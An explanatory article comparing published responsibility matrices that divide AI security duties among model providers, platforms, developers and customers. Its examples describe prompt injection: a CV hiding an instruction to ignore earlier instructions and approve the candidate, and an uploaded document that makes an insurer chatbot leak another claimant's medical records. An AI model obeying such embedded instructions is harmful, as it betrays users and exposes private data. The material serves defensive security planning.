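# Responsibility matrices for AI security: how they divide duties between providers and customers

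## What is a responsibility matrix for AI security?

A responsibility matrix for AI security is a grid that shows which organisation must secure which part of an AI system. The columns are usually deployment types, such as buying a finished product, calling a model that another company runs, or running a model oneself. The rows are security domains, which are groups of related tasks such as access control or incident response. Each cell lists the party that has to do the work. Companies use these grids to compare vendors, to write contracts, and to work out whose protection failed after an incident.

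The grid below simplifies the tables in the *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026) from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry project with contributors from companies including Cisco, Meta, Anthropic and IBM.

| Security domain | Finished product | Hosted API | Self-hosted model on rented machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data governance | Customer | Customer | Customer |
| Application safety | Provider | Customer | Customer |
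| Model serving | Provider | Provider | Customer |
| Computing hardware | Provider | Provider | Provider |

A hosted API lets the customer's software send text over a network to a model that someone else runs, and get text back. A self-hosted model is a copy that the customer runs on machines it owns or rents.

Each row shows who is responsible for one duty under each deployment option. Application safety, for example, means the checks and filters in the software around the model. The vendor of a finished assistant such as ChatGPT builds them, but a company that makes its own assistant has to build them itself, whether it uses a hosted API or runs the model. Each column shows how the duties are divided under one option. A company considering a hosted API can read down that column and see that it must govern its data and make its application safe, while the provider runs the model and the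 hardware. Each cell assigns a single duty under one option. "Customer" in the model-serving row of the self-hosted column means that the customer installs, patches and monitors the software that loads the model and answers requests.

The table simplifies heavily by putting one name in each cell. CoSAI's fuller tables give both the provider and the customer duties almost everywhere. With a hosted API, for instance, the customer designs the application and its safety systems, but the provider supplies the development tools and the infrastructure for deploying it. The bottom row also applies only to rented machines. A company that runs the model in its own data centre has to secure the hardware as well.

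### The cloud grid

AI responsibility matrices descend from cloud computing, the renting of computers and software over a network. The standard terms come from *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It sorts cloud services into three types by how much the customer controls. With infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the customer rents processing, storage and network capacity and installs its own choice of operating systems and applications. With platform as a service (PaaS), the customer brings its own applications, but the provider controls the operating systems and servers they run on. With software as a service (SaaS), the provider also runs the application, and the customer can change little more than some settings for its own users. Microsoft's *Describe the shared responsibility model*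 gives Microsoft 365 as one example of SaaS.

Mell and Grance wrote about control, and security duties follow fairly directly from it. A customer that cannot reach the operating system cannot patch it, so the provider must. The *Shared Responsibility Model* from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, assigns security "of" the cloud to AWS and security "in" the cloud to the customer. The split depends on the product. A customer that rents a virtual server from AWS must patch the server's operating system and configure its firewall. A customer that only stores files there does neither, but must still manage the data, choose among the encryption options and set the permissions.

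Microsoft's *Shared responsibility in the cloud* gives the customer four responsibilities under every type of service: its data, its endpoints (the laptops and phones that connect), its accounts, and managing who has access to what. The general rule of the shared responsibility model is therefore that the provider secures the service, and the customer secures its own data, identities and settings. The customer keeps these duties because only it knows who has left the company or which of its files are confidential.

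The US National Security Agency's *Uphold the Cloud Shared Responsibility Model* (2024) warns that customers tend to assume the provider protects more than it does. Cloud platforms apply a customer's settings automatically, so nobody at the provider questions a bad one, and the provider has no duty to detect an intrusion that a customer's mistake made possible. The agency also warns that individual products, especially SaaS products, depart from the general division of duties. One remedy is for customers to draw up a separate responsibility matrix for each cloud project, as Sheck (2024) recommends in *What is the Shared Responsibility Model in the Cloud?*, written for the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit security body.

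When AWS calls a control (a specific measure that reduces a security risk) "shared", it means that AWS and the customer each have a separate part to do, rather than one job to do together. In its main example, patching, AWS patches the infrastructure and the customer patches its own operating systems and applications. CoSAI uses the word in much the same way for AI, to mean that both parties have defined obligations that complement each other. A cell marked "shared" should therefore stand for at least two separate jobs, and readers need to know what those jobs are to tell who does what.

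### The parties

A cloud grid has two parties. An AI system commonly involves five.

- The model provider trains an AI model and releases it or offers access to it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta are examples.
- The platform provider supplies the computing and hosting services on which the model runs, as AWS does with its Bedrock service.
- The application developer builds the software around the model, such as a chatbot or a tool for sorting insurance claims.
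- The customer is the organisation that puts the system to use, whether it bought the system or built it.
- The end user is the person who types the question, often an employee or a client of the customer.

Published frameworks divide the parties slightly differently and use different names for them. CoSAI distinguishes eight parties. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Controls Matrix* (2025) has five, which differ somewhat from the five above. It adds an "orchestrated service provider", which offers a platform for integrating and governing models, and a cloud company underneath it, and it leaves out the individual end user.

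One company can hold several of these roles. Google trains models, rents out cloud infrastructure, runs the Vertex AI platform where other companies build applications, and sells Gemini as a finished assistant. A business that subscribes to Gemini therefore deals with one vendor in three roles. A business that builds its own chatbot on Anthropic's Claude through AWS Bedrock deals with two vendors, and is both application developer and customer. If it moves to a self-hosted model in its own data centre, it also becomes a platform provider, because CoSAI counts in-house infrastructure teams as platform providers. A software firm that sells an AI product is a provider to its clients and a customer of the companies whose model and platform it uses. A cell marked "provider" is therefore of little use until someone adds the company's name.

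### Doing the work and answering for it

Naming a party for a task doesn't specify what that party must do. Many organisations specify this with a RACI chart, a project-management tool whose letters stand for responsible, accountable, consulted and informed. In *Roles and Responsibility Matrix (RACI Chart)*, a guide from the University of California, San Francisco, the chart lists tasks down the side and job functions across the top. The responsible person does the work, and the accountable person answers for it. Each task can have only one accountable person. People whose advice is needed beforehand are marked as consulted, and people who need to hear about the result are marked as informed.

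Suppose a bank hires an outside firm to run its AI assistant, and one row of the chart reads "close the accounts of employees who leave".

| Task | Outside firm's administrator | Bank's head of IT security | Human resources | Line manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close the accounts of employees who leave | R | A | C | I |

When an employee leaves, the administrator closes the account, human resources supplies the leaving date, and the line manager is told that the account is closed. If the former employee logs in a month later, the administrator has failed to do the task, but the head of IT security has to answer for it. The same separation applies between companies. Sheck says an organisation can delegate the management of a risk but not the accountability for it.

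A RACI chart and a cloud-style grid look alike but work differently. A RACI chart has parties in its columns and letters in its cells, and it describes one arrangement. A cloud-style grid has deployment types in its columns and parties in its cells, so it can show how duties move between arrangements. However, it usually has no room to separate the party that does the work from the party that is accountable for it.

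### Some technical terms

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an AI system as one or more models combined with other components, such as user interfaces and content filters. A model consists largely of its weights, the very large set of numbers produced by training that determines how the model turns input into output. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run or alter the model. Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download, and such models are called open-weight models.

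There are several ways to adapt a model to a particular job. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights by training it further on additional data, such as a company's past support conversations. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the application developer places before the user's messages, perhaps telling the model to answer only questions about insurance and to keep a polite tone. With retrieval, the software searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the user's question and adds them to the model's input. Neither a system prompt nor retrieval changes the weights. Many sources call retrieval of this kind retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, and Microsoft refers to "grounding" the prompt in its guidance on shared responsibility for AI. The model's input may therefore contain text from the developer, the user, and whoever wrote the documents.

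A guardrail is a filter or rule around a model that blocks unwanted inputs, outputs or actions. Microsoft's guidance places safety systems both in the platform that runs the model and in the application built on it, so a single chatbot may have two sets of guardrails with different owners.

Prompt injection is an attack in which text in a model's input makes the model follow the attacker's instructions. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which David C wrote for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, gives the example of a recruitment tool that uses a model to score CVs against a job's requirements. A candidate hides a sentence in their CV telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions and approve the candidate for interview, and the model may comply. The candidate needs no access to the recruiter's system beyond submitting the CV.

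An agent is an AI system that chooses actions and carries them out through software tools. It might send emails, change database records or place orders. Prompt injection is more dangerous in an agent because the attacker can make the agent use its tools. David C advises designers to assume the worst case, that an attacker could do anything possible with direct access to those tools.

### Why the cloud grid does not carry over unchanged

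In announcing its framework, CoSAI (2026) observed that when an AI system fails, the model provider blames the configuration, the cloud provider blames its customer, and the application team blames the limits of the model. The responsibility matrix used for cloud computing has only two parties, the provider and the customer, while these disputes involve three.

The extra side comes from the model, a separate component with its own maker. The operating system on a rented server also often comes from neither the cloud company nor the customer, but the cloud grid still works well enough because whoever runs the operating system can install the maker's patches. Models are harder to fit in because a weakness in a model's behaviour lies in the weights, and a platform that only hosts the model will often have to wait for a new version or build protection around the old one. The platform also cannot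 document training data that it never saw. CoSAI therefore gives the model provider its own layer in the grid, with duties such as recording where the training data came from and disclosing known vulnerabilities. Even those duties may not stay with the model provider. Oracle A-Team's *At the Crossroads of Cloud and AI*, a vendor's blog post, notes that responsibility for a model's integrity can pass to the customer once the customer deploys its own copy.

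The other difficulty is that ordinary text can change what an AI system does. In the cloud grid, the customer protects data by encrypting it and limiting who can read it. Stored data is not supposed to act as commands. Attackers have long found ways around this, most famously with SQL injection, in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database executes them. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's input separately, so that the database never treats the input as a command. David C argues that language models offer no such separation. They predict what comes next from a single stream of text that contains both instructions and documents, so prompt injection may never have a complete fix. Microsoft's guidance points out that even without an attacker, a generative interface gives users a degree of influence over the output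 that used to belong to the application's designers.

This is a problem for a grid whose rows are meant to be separate. The candidate's CV belongs in the data row, which is the customer's responsibility under every deployment type. The hidden sentence in the CV changes how the application behaves, and application safety is the provider's responsibility if the recruiter bought the tool as a finished product. The sentence works only because the model is susceptible to it, so the model provider is also involved, but the small grid at the start has no row for the model provider.

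## How is such a matrix built?

Building a responsibility matrix takes six steps. The builder lists the deployment types, chooses the rows, lists the parties, decides what a cell may contain, fills the cells by a stated rule, and tests the matrix on an imagined incident. The early choices limit the later ones. If one row combines two jobs, the builder cannot later assign them to different parties.

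### Listing the deployment types

The shortest list of columns consists of the three cloud service types, IaaS, PaaS and SaaS, which Microsoft uses for AI. The open-source *AI Security Shared Responsibility Model* by Mike Privette has eight columns. It adds models on the company's own premises, ordinary software with AI built in, agents, coding assistants, and systems based on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools and data.

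A longer list makes it easier for a company to find its own situation, but the columns start to overlap. Privette files GitHub Copilot under coding assistants, while CoSAI files it under finished products. If a matrix has both columns, a company that uses Copilot could read either one and might find different duties in each.

*From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo et al., 2026), a review of 120 studies on the security of AI models delivered as cloud services, avoids this by defining deployment types by who controls which layer of the system. Two products then belong in the same column if the same parties control the same layers, whatever their purpose. This definition also reveals arrangements that a three-column grid misses. For instance, a reseller may pass a customer's requests to a model that another company runs, and the customer usually can't verify which model processed them.

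Many companies will need more than one column even for a single system. A chatbot might use a hosted API to write its answers and a self-hosted model to search documents. CoSAI therefore suggests choosing a deployment type for each component.

### Choosing the rows

Rows can be layers, domains, assets or single controls.

| Type of row | Example | Advantage | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer | The application | There are few rows, and each matches a part of the system | Work that crosses layers, such as incident response, has no row |
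| Domain | Access control | Security teams already divide their work this way | One domain can contain jobs for several parties |
| Asset | Training data | The company can check the rows against its inventory | Some duties, such as staff training, protect no particular asset |
| Control | Encrypt stored data | Each row is one job that someone can check | There are hundreds of rows |

CoSAI uses five layers and Privette uses 16 domains, while the Cloud Security Alliance works at the level of individual controls. Its AI Controls Matrix had 243 controls in 2025, and the current version has 247, grouped into 18 domains (Bregkou, 2026, *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*).

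The builder can also start from the stages of the system's life. *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of AI governance, lists the jobs that need an owner, from model design and validation to incident response, redress for users and notifying regulators. A builder who starts from a technical diagram can easily miss redress and notification, because neither belongs to a piece of software.

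### A stated rule for rows: the AI Defense Matrix

*The AI Defense Matrix*, by Zeltser and Yu, presents a grid whose rows are eight kinds of AI asset, including training data, models and the identities of AI agents. Zeltser and Yu publish the test they use to decide what gets a row. The columns are the six functions of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. Each cell contains controls or types of tool. For example, the "protect" cell for agent identities includes short-lived credentials. Zeltser and Yu present the grid as a way to assign ownership, but no cell names a party, so users have to add the owners themselves.

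An asset gets a row only if defending it takes AI-specific knowledge, processes or tools. A server that runs language models qualifies because whoever secures it has to understand how the software loads model files and where those files came from. General-purpose containers, the standard packages in which companies run software, don't qualify, so Zeltser and Yu leave them to Yu's older Cyber Defense Matrix, which covers security in general. Two assets share a row when the same team defends both with the same tools. Zeltser and Yu also decided against a separate row for prompts. They put user prompts in the row for data the system handles while running, and system prompts in the row for the tools that direct the model.

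An explicit test lets critics make specific objections, and Zeltser and Yu log each change and the reason for it. Writing for the security training company SANS, Zeltser said the two were not certain they had grouped the eight assets correctly and were surveying security leaders before the next revision.

The grid works well for its main purpose of finding gaps in a company's defences or in the market for security tools. Zeltser has mapped 239 products onto it and found that some cells are crowded and others are empty. But the row test would leave too much out of a responsibility matrix. Patching an ordinary server takes no AI-specific work, yet someone has to do it, and an attacker who breaks into that server may be able to copy the model.

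The merging rule also causes problems when a matrix divides duties between parties. Self-hosted models and models run by a vendor share a row, and its "respond" cell lists both rolling back the model and coordinating with the provider. A company that holds the weights can roll back the model itself, but one that uses a hosted API has to ask the provider to do it. A better rule for a responsibility matrix is to split any row in which two jobs could fall to different parties under the same deployment type.

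### Listing the parties

Lists of parties tend to grow. *Shared Responsibility Model for AI*, the proposal behind CoSAI's framework, named three: customers, service providers and model providers. The published framework has eight. The proposal estimated that the work would take a week or two, listed scope creep as a drawback and asked whether the model was too complex to implement.

A party is worth adding when it can do something no other party on the list can. Resellers, for example, choose where a customer's requests go. Zhou and colleagues also count people who write the web pages and documents that end up in a model's input. These people matter a great deal for prompt injection, but they have no agreement with anyone and can't be given a duty. They belong in the threat analysis, and the matrix should assign another party to deal with what they write.

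### Deciding what a cell may contain

The simplest set of labels is "provider", "shared" and "customer". For cloud computing, the Cloud Security Alliance splits "shared" in two, as its panel discussion *Implementing the Shared Security Responsibility Model in the Cloud* (2024) explains. A control is "shared independent" if each party does its part separately, and "shared dependent" if one party must give something to the other. Keeping an inventory of suppliers is shared independent, because each company lists its own. Reviewing whether controls work is shared dependent, because the customer needs the provider's assessment to complete its own, according to the Alliance's *Implementing CCM* (2025).

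A cell can also use RACI letters or describe the work in words. Here is how one duty, filtering harmful inputs and outputs, might look under a hosted API.

| Vocabulary | Entry |
|---|---|
| Provider, shared or customer | Shared |
| Cloud Security Alliance labels | Shared dependent |
| RACI | Application developer: A and R. Platform provider: R |
| Description | The platform provider runs the default filter and documents what it blocks. The developer sets its strictness, tests it on the application's own cases and adds any filters that are missing. |

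Only the description is specific enough for an engineer to act on, but it takes the longest to write and goes out of date whenever the platform provider changes its filter. The RACI entry shows who is accountable for the filtering, but its two Rs don't show how the companies divide the work. A single word is the easiest to scan across a whole grid, though it is the least useful to someone who has to act on it.

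CoSAI keeps the RACI rule that each activity has one accountable party. Anyone can check whether a matrix follows this rule by counting the accountable parties for each activity. If two companies each control half of an activity, the builder must split it.

### How large the grid becomes

The builder can now work out how many entries the grid needs. Privette's eight deployment types and 16 domains make 8 × 16 = 128 cells. If every cell must cover what each of five parties does, there are 128 × 5 = 640 assignments. An earlier version, with four deployment types and 12 domains, had only 48 cells. A ninth deployment type would add 16 cells and 80 assignments.

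| Grid | Dimensions | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| CoSAI's main grid | 5 layers × 4 deployment types | 20 |
| AI Defense Matrix | 8 assets × 6 functions | 48 |
| Privette | 16 domains × 8 deployment types | 128 |
| Cloud Controls Matrix | 197 controls × 3 cloud service types | 591 |
| AI Controls Matrix | 247 controls × 5 parties | 1,235 |

The count in the last row includes the five roles in the Cloud Security Alliance's *Agent Shared Security and Safety Responsibility Model* (2026) but not deployment types. With eight deployment types, it would be 9,880.

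A grid of 20 cells fits on one page, and a manager can read it in a few minutes, but it is vague because each cell covers so much. CoSAI's application layer includes the application's design, its plugins and data connections, its safety systems and the security of its integrations. Marking the whole layer "shared" does little to show who is responsible when a plugin leaks data.

Detailed grids solve that problem but take a lot of work to maintain. The Cloud Security Alliance's volunteers and staff took 14 months to write guidance on who does what for the 197 cloud controls, and the largest cloud companies reviewed it. The panel that presented the guidance said nobody could give an exact allocation for every service, so each customer has to adapt it to its own vendors and keep that version current. The Alliance calls for a review of supply chain agreements at least once a year. At five minutes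 per entry, checking 20 cells takes under two hours, while checking 640 assignments takes about 53. A company that skips the review may be worse off than one with a vague grid, because people tend to trust a precise entry even when it is wrong.

One solution is to keep a short grid for general readers and add detail only where it matters. CoSAI does roughly this, with a one-page grid at the front and tables of individual components in an appendix. A company could go further and write detailed entries only for the rows where a mistake would be serious or the parties already disagree.

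### Filling the cells

One possible rule for filling cells is Privette's "Control = Responsibility", meaning that a party with more control has more to secure. This is a sensible start, but "control" can mean running a component or being able to change it. The same party usually has both kinds of control over a rented server, but often not over an AI model.

Suppose an insurer hires a software firm to build a chatbot for claimants. The chatbot uses a model on a cloud platform, and only the model's maker can change the weights. One claimant uploads a document with a hidden instruction that makes the chatbot reveal another claimant's medical records. The duty to assign is "prevent instructions hidden in documents from exposing other people's records".

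| Rule | Party | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Who operates the component? | Platform provider | It runs the model that followed the instruction |
| Who can change it? | Model provider | Only it can retrain the model to resist such instructions |
| Who can see whether the control works? | Application developer (the software firm) | Its software assembles the model's input and receives the output |
| Who can fix it most cheaply? | Customer (the insurer) | It owns the database and can limit each chat to one claimant's file |
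| Who bears the loss? | End user (the other claimant) | The medical records are theirs |

Five reasonable rules lead to five different parties.

Assigning each duty to whoever operates the component is the easiest rule to apply, because it is usually obvious who runs what. But the operator may be unable to repair the component, like the platform provider here. Assigning the duty to whoever can change the component avoids that problem, but that party's fix may be slow or incomplete. For example, retraining might make the model more resistant to hidden instructions without making it safe.

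The visibility rule has a different problem, because the party with the best view may be the one that needs checking. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a provider that secretly substitutes a cheaper model for the one it sold, which a customer can't detect from individual answers. They also cite a 2024 audit of nine companies offering Meta's Llama models, in which 11 of the 31 services tested gave outputs that differed statistically from those of Meta's published weights. The auditors could make that comparison because the weights were public. With a closed model, a customer can only compare the service with its own past behaviour.

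*Delegation Rights* (2026), an analysis of AI agents that act for people on online platforms, proposes a rule similar to the one about the cheapest fix. It gives responsibility to the party best placed to "prevent, monitor, or control" the risk. This works when one party is best placed to do all three, but in the insurer's case, the software firm is better placed to monitor and the insurer to prevent. Cost is also hard to establish, because each company has an interest in claiming that the other could do the job for less.

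The party that bears the loss wants the protection to work, but may not be able to provide it. The claimant, for example, can't change the insurer's database. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk, most of them much broader than computer security. The experts rated users and the affected public as the most vulnerable, but gave them at most moderate responsibility. They assigned the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments and other governance bodies. Saeri and colleagues point out that this leaves the parties who should act with weaker incentives to do so. A matrix therefore shouldn't give a party a task just because it bears the loss, but that is a good reason to let it see evidence that someone else has done the task.

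Whatever rule the builder uses, each duty must go to a party that can carry it out. Zhou and colleagues examined 50 defences from the research literature and found that customers or their developers could deploy 20 on their own. The other 30, including every defence based on cryptography or special hardware, needed the provider. For example, some providers use a cache to answer repeated prompts faster. If customers share the cache, one can use differences in response time to test guesses about another's prompts. Customers cannot separate the cache themselves, so assigning them this duty would not protect their prompts.

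When the rules assign a duty to different parties, the duty is usually too broad. CoSAI discusses a similar chatbot leak and divides the work among four parties. The model provider is responsible for the model's susceptibility and for documenting known weaknesses, and the platform provider for isolating its customers from one another. The application developer is responsible for guardrails, input checks and access controls, and the organisation using the chatbot for deciding which data it may access. Whoever builds the insurer's matrix could split the duty in the same way, then rule out the parties that can't do each smaller task and choose the one that can do it most cheaply. For example, the task of limiting each chat to one claimant's file would go to the insurer with little dispute.

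### Trying the grid on an imagined incident

The last step is a tabletop exercise, in which people talk through an imagined incident. CoSAI schedules these exercises for the third month of implementing its framework, along with tests of coordination between vendors. For the leaked medical records, the group would go through events in order and look up in the matrix who notices the leak, who switches off the chatbot, who tells the claimant and who repairs the fault. The matrix needs correcting if any of these steps has no name against it, or has two names without an explanation of how they divide the work.

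CoSAI's division of duties for the chatbot leak has a gap of this kind. Its four parties have many duties before the attack, and the organisation using the chatbot maintains the response procedures. But none of them is responsible for noticing that records are leaking, and the response can't start until somebody notices. In the insurer's grid, the fix would be a new row, "review chatbot logs for unusual requests for records", assigned to the software firm because it holds the logs.

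One incident tests only the cells it touches, so it helps to try another that starts elsewhere. Zhou and colleagues describe a useful one, in which an application that searches the web reaches its model through a reseller. Instructions on an attacker's web page enter the model's input, and the application sends private data to the attacker. Meanwhile, another customer of the same model service infers the application's system prompt from cache timing, and the reseller switches to a cheaper model and overstates the usage on its bill. A matrix with only "provider" and "customer" in its cells might be enough to assign duties for the web page attack, but it would be hard to apply to the reseller, which is a provider to the application's developer and a customer of the company that runs the model.

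## How do the main published matrices differ?

Since 2023, companies, industry groups and a European standards body have published at least seven schemes for dividing AI security work. Four keep the cloud grid's layout, with deployment types across the top, and differ mainly in how finely they divide the system and how many parties they list. Two others assign each duty to a named role and leave out deployment types. AWS sorts a customer's uses of AI into five classes and gives advice on each, but doesn't name an owner for each control.

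### Schemes that extend the cloud grid

The oldest of the seven is a blog post from July 2023. Manral (2023), in *Generative AI*, applied the three cloud service types to AI. He divided duties between the AI service provider, which sells AI services, and the AI service user, which builds applications with them. Under IaaS, the user trains an existing model further on its own data and hosts the result. Under PaaS, the user calls a model that the provider hosts, such as those in Microsoft's Azure OpenAI. Under SaaS, the user subscribes to a product with AI features, such as Microsoft 365 or Salesforce. For each type, Manral described who secures parts such as the infrastructure, the model, the prompts and the application.

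Two of these assignments are hard to defend. Manral made the user responsible for the security of the physical infrastructure under IaaS, although the provider supplies the machines and is responsible for their physical security in the ordinary cloud grid. Under SaaS, he gave the user application security and much of the prompt filtering, while noting that the user has no access to the model or its training. A law firm that subscribes to Microsoft 365, for example, can't fix a flaw in Microsoft's code. The problem may be that he defined the user as a company that builds applications, which leaves no role for a company that only subscribes to them. Manral offered the post as early terminology and asked for comments.

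Microsoft divides an AI system into three layers. The platform layer contains the model and the machines it runs on, the application layer contains the software people use to reach the model, and the usage layer covers what people do with it. Microsoft describes the columns of its matrix as running from a model that the customer builds on Azure, through an application that the customer builds on Azure's AI services, to finished products such as Copilot.

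Under Microsoft's general rule, whoever performs a task is responsible for its security, though the provider may let the customer change some settings. This is the operator rule from the insurer example, with the same drawback. Microsoft's explanation also covers only two parties, the customer and the AI provider, so a company that uses an OpenAI model through Azure can't tell from it whether Microsoft or OpenAI has to fix a weakness in the model.

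The usage layer covers more than the accounts and devices that the cloud grid emphasizes. Users strongly influence an AI system's output, so the layer's tasks include updating acceptable use policies and teaching employees how attackers can trick them with convincing fake text, voices and videos.

Privette kept the division between provider and customer but added many more rows and columns, including columns for particular kinds of product. He describes 12 of the 16 domains as traditional, including access control, data privacy and incident response. The four later domains are agent governance, the security of AI-generated code, protection against false information in a model's context, and integration between AI systems. Each cell assigns the work to the provider, the customer or both.

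Privette intends the grid for companies that have not yet decided how to deploy AI, and lists its lack of technical depth as a limitation. He describes Microsoft's approach as specific to one vendor and the Cloud Security Alliance's models as too narrow because they focus on the cloud.

CoSAI's contributors considered adopting Microsoft's model instead of writing their own. The original proposal, *Shared Responsibility Model for AI*, objects that Microsoft's model had no place for the rules of particular industries and regions and that it predated agents. The finished framework cites both Manral's and Microsoft's models as ones it extends. CoSAI kept Microsoft's three layers and widened the usage layer to include compliance with industry rules, such as those on AI in medical devices. It also added an information layer for data and its owners, and a layer for the model provider.

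CoSAI's main grid has four columns: finished products, managed platforms such as AWS Bedrock, platforms for building agents, and rented infrastructure. Each cell has one entry for the customer and one for the provider, and most entries use the labels "provider-managed", "shared" or "customer-owned". The appendix tables leave out deployment types. They list components such as content filtering and mark each of up to five parties as accountable, responsible, supporting or not involved.

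CoSAI also describes eight "personas", or types of party. It divides the provider's side more finely than the earlier schemes do, with separate personas for the company that trains a model, the company that runs the software answering requests and the company that owns the machines. CoSAI matches each persona to a role in ISO/IEC 22989, an international standard for AI terminology. The personas, the main grid and the component tables are not always consistent with one another.

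### Schemes that assign duties to roles

The Cloud Security Alliance, which had published Manral's post, took a different approach in its own AI Controls Matrix, a spreadsheet with one control per row. Catteddu (2025), in *Introducing the CSA AI Controls Matrix*, explained that ownership is one of five attributes recorded for every control. The others are whether the control is specific to AI, which part of the technology it concerns, when in the system's life it applies, and which threats it addresses. A model provider could use these attributes to find, for example, its own controls against data poisoning, an attack that plants malicious examples in training data.

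The Alliance released version 1.1 in June 2026, adding four controls. According to Bregkou, the matrix now includes everything in the latest version of the Alliance's older list for cloud computing, so a company can use one document for both cloud and AI. Of the 18 domains, only the one for securing models, which has 13 controls, is entirely new.

The guidance for each role divides duties more finely than a two-party grid can. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) makes only the model provider responsible for hardening a model against attack, because the work requires access to the weights. All five roles are involved in preparing for a model to fail. Each sets reliability targets, but the application provider and the orchestrated service provider (the company whose platform connects and manages the models) are responsible for arranging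 a backup model.

However, the matrix has no deployment types, so a company has to work out which roles it holds before it can find its duties, and again if it starts running the model itself.

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) also assigns duties by role. It was published as a technical specification in April 2025 and became a full European Standard that December. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards. Wired-Gov reports that it builds on the UK government's code of practice for AI cyber security and on earlier guidelines from the British and American cyber security agencies.

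The ETSI standard has 13 principles in five phases, from design to end of life. It defines five roles and assigns nearly all the duties to three of them. Developers create or adapt a model or system, System Operators deploy and maintain it, and Data Custodians control the data it uses. The other two roles, End-users and Affected Entities, mainly receive information and support.

Twelve of the 13 principles begin with a line naming the roles they mainly apply to. Developers appear in all twelve, System Operators in eleven and Data Custodians in three, so these lines do little to divide the work. The numbered provisions under each principle are more specific. For example, System Operators must log what the system and its users do, while Developers must provide security updates where possible and notify System Operators. But the definition of a Developer covers both the company that trains a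 model and the firm that builds a chatbot with it, so a provision addressed to Developers often doesn't establish which of the two is responsible.

### The AWS scoping matrix

AWS calls its *AI Security Scoping Matrix* "a mental model to classify use cases", though it looks like a responsibility matrix. Its five scopes are ordered from the least to the most customer ownership of the model and its data.

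- **Scope 1:** employees use a public AI service, such as a chatbot on a website.
- **Scope 2:** the company uses business software with built-in AI, under an agreement with the vendor.
- **Scope 3:** the company builds its own application on another company's model, which it reaches through an API.
- **Scope 4:** the company fine-tunes an existing model on its own data.
- **Scope 5:** the company trains a model from scratch.

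The other side of the matrix lists five disciplines: governance and compliance, legal and privacy, risk management, controls, and resilience. For each combination of scope and discipline, AWS suggests what the customer should consider. Under governance, a company in Scope 1 should favour public data, because the provider may use whatever employees type in to improve its service. A company in Scope 2 should look for contract terms that keep its data out of training. Under resilience, companies in Scopes 3 to 5 should allow for slow responses to complex prompts and plan how to retry failed requests.

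This is useful for deciding how much security work a project needs. The scopes also separate fine-tuning from training a model from scratch, which the three cloud types don't. But AWS says almost nothing about its own duties, and the scopes are based on who owns the model and data rather than who runs them. A company that downloads an open-weight model and runs it unchanged doesn't clearly fit any scope, because Scope 3 is for models used through an API and Scope 4 is for fine-tuned models. CoSAI said in May 2026 that AWS had published no shared responsibility model for AI, so CoSAI evidently didn't count the scoping matrix as one.

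### The seven schemes side by side

| Scheme | Rows | Columns | Parties | Content of a cell | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manral | Topics such as infrastructure, models and prompts | 3 cloud service types | 2 | A description of who does what | Propose common terms |
| Microsoft | 3 layers | 3 cloud service types | 2 | The party responsible | Help customers choose and secure AI services |
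| AWS | 5 disciplines | 5 scopes | Mainly the customer | Advice | Classify uses and set priorities |
| Privette | 16 domains | 8 deployment types | 2 | Provider, shared or customer | Agree on ownership before deployment |
| Cloud Security Alliance | 247 controls in 18 domains | 5 attributes, including ownership | 5 | The roles that apply the control | Implement and audit controls |
| CoSAI | 5 layers | 4 deployment types | 8 | Provider-managed, shared, customer-owned or not applicable | Find one accountable party per component |
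| ETSI | 13 principles | None | 5 | Requirements and recommendations for named roles | Set a minimum standard |

Most schemes that distinguish deployment types divide duties only between a provider and a customer, and most that assign duties to more parties leave out deployment types. CoSAI includes both deployment types and more parties, but usually in separate tables. Someone who wants to know what a platform provider must do for a fine-tuned model therefore has to combine two tables or two schemes.

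One small CoSAI table lists seven kinds of text that go into a model and names the party responsible for each under IaaS, PaaS and SaaS. For instance, the customer is responsible for the system prompt under IaaS and PaaS, but the application developer is responsible for it in a finished product. A full matrix in this form would be more useful than most published ones, but also much larger.

### Who filters the inputs?

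The schemes disagree about who is responsible for duties such as input filtering and model provenance. Input filtering means checking what goes into a model and blocking anything harmful. Model provenance is the record of where a model and its training data came from, and a way to check that a copy is genuine. The table below shows who has each duty under each scheme when a company builds an application on a hosted API.

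| Scheme | Input filtering | Model provenance |
|---|---|---|
| Manral | Mostly the customer, with some help from the provider | Provider |
| Microsoft | Provider at the platform, customer in the application | Nobody named in the written guidance |
| AWS | Customer | Nobody named, but the customer checks the legal terms |
| Privette | No separate row; closest are application security and model security | No separate row; closest is supply chain security |
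| Cloud Security Alliance | Model, cloud, orchestrated service and application providers | The same four |
| CoSAI | Model provider accountable, organisation using the system responsible | Model provider |
| ETSI | Developers, System Operators and Data Custodians | Developers, with a check by System Operators |

In the insurer's chatbot example, a claimant uploads a document containing a hidden instruction. Manral assigns the filtering of that document mostly to the software firm, because the firm builds the application. Microsoft describes two filters, one in the platform and one in the application. The platform filter looks for broad categories of harmful input, such as hate and attempts to bypass the model's safeguards. The application filter inspects everything the software assembles for the model, including material from connected data sources. Microsoft would run the platform filter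 if the model were on Azure, and the software firm would have to provide the application filter.

For companies that build their own applications, AWS advises restricting access to data before it reaches the model. A language model can't limit each user to certain parts of its input the way a database can limit each user to certain records. The insurer could follow this advice by limiting each chat to one claimant's file. AWS recommends its own filtering product, Bedrock Guardrails, as additional protection.

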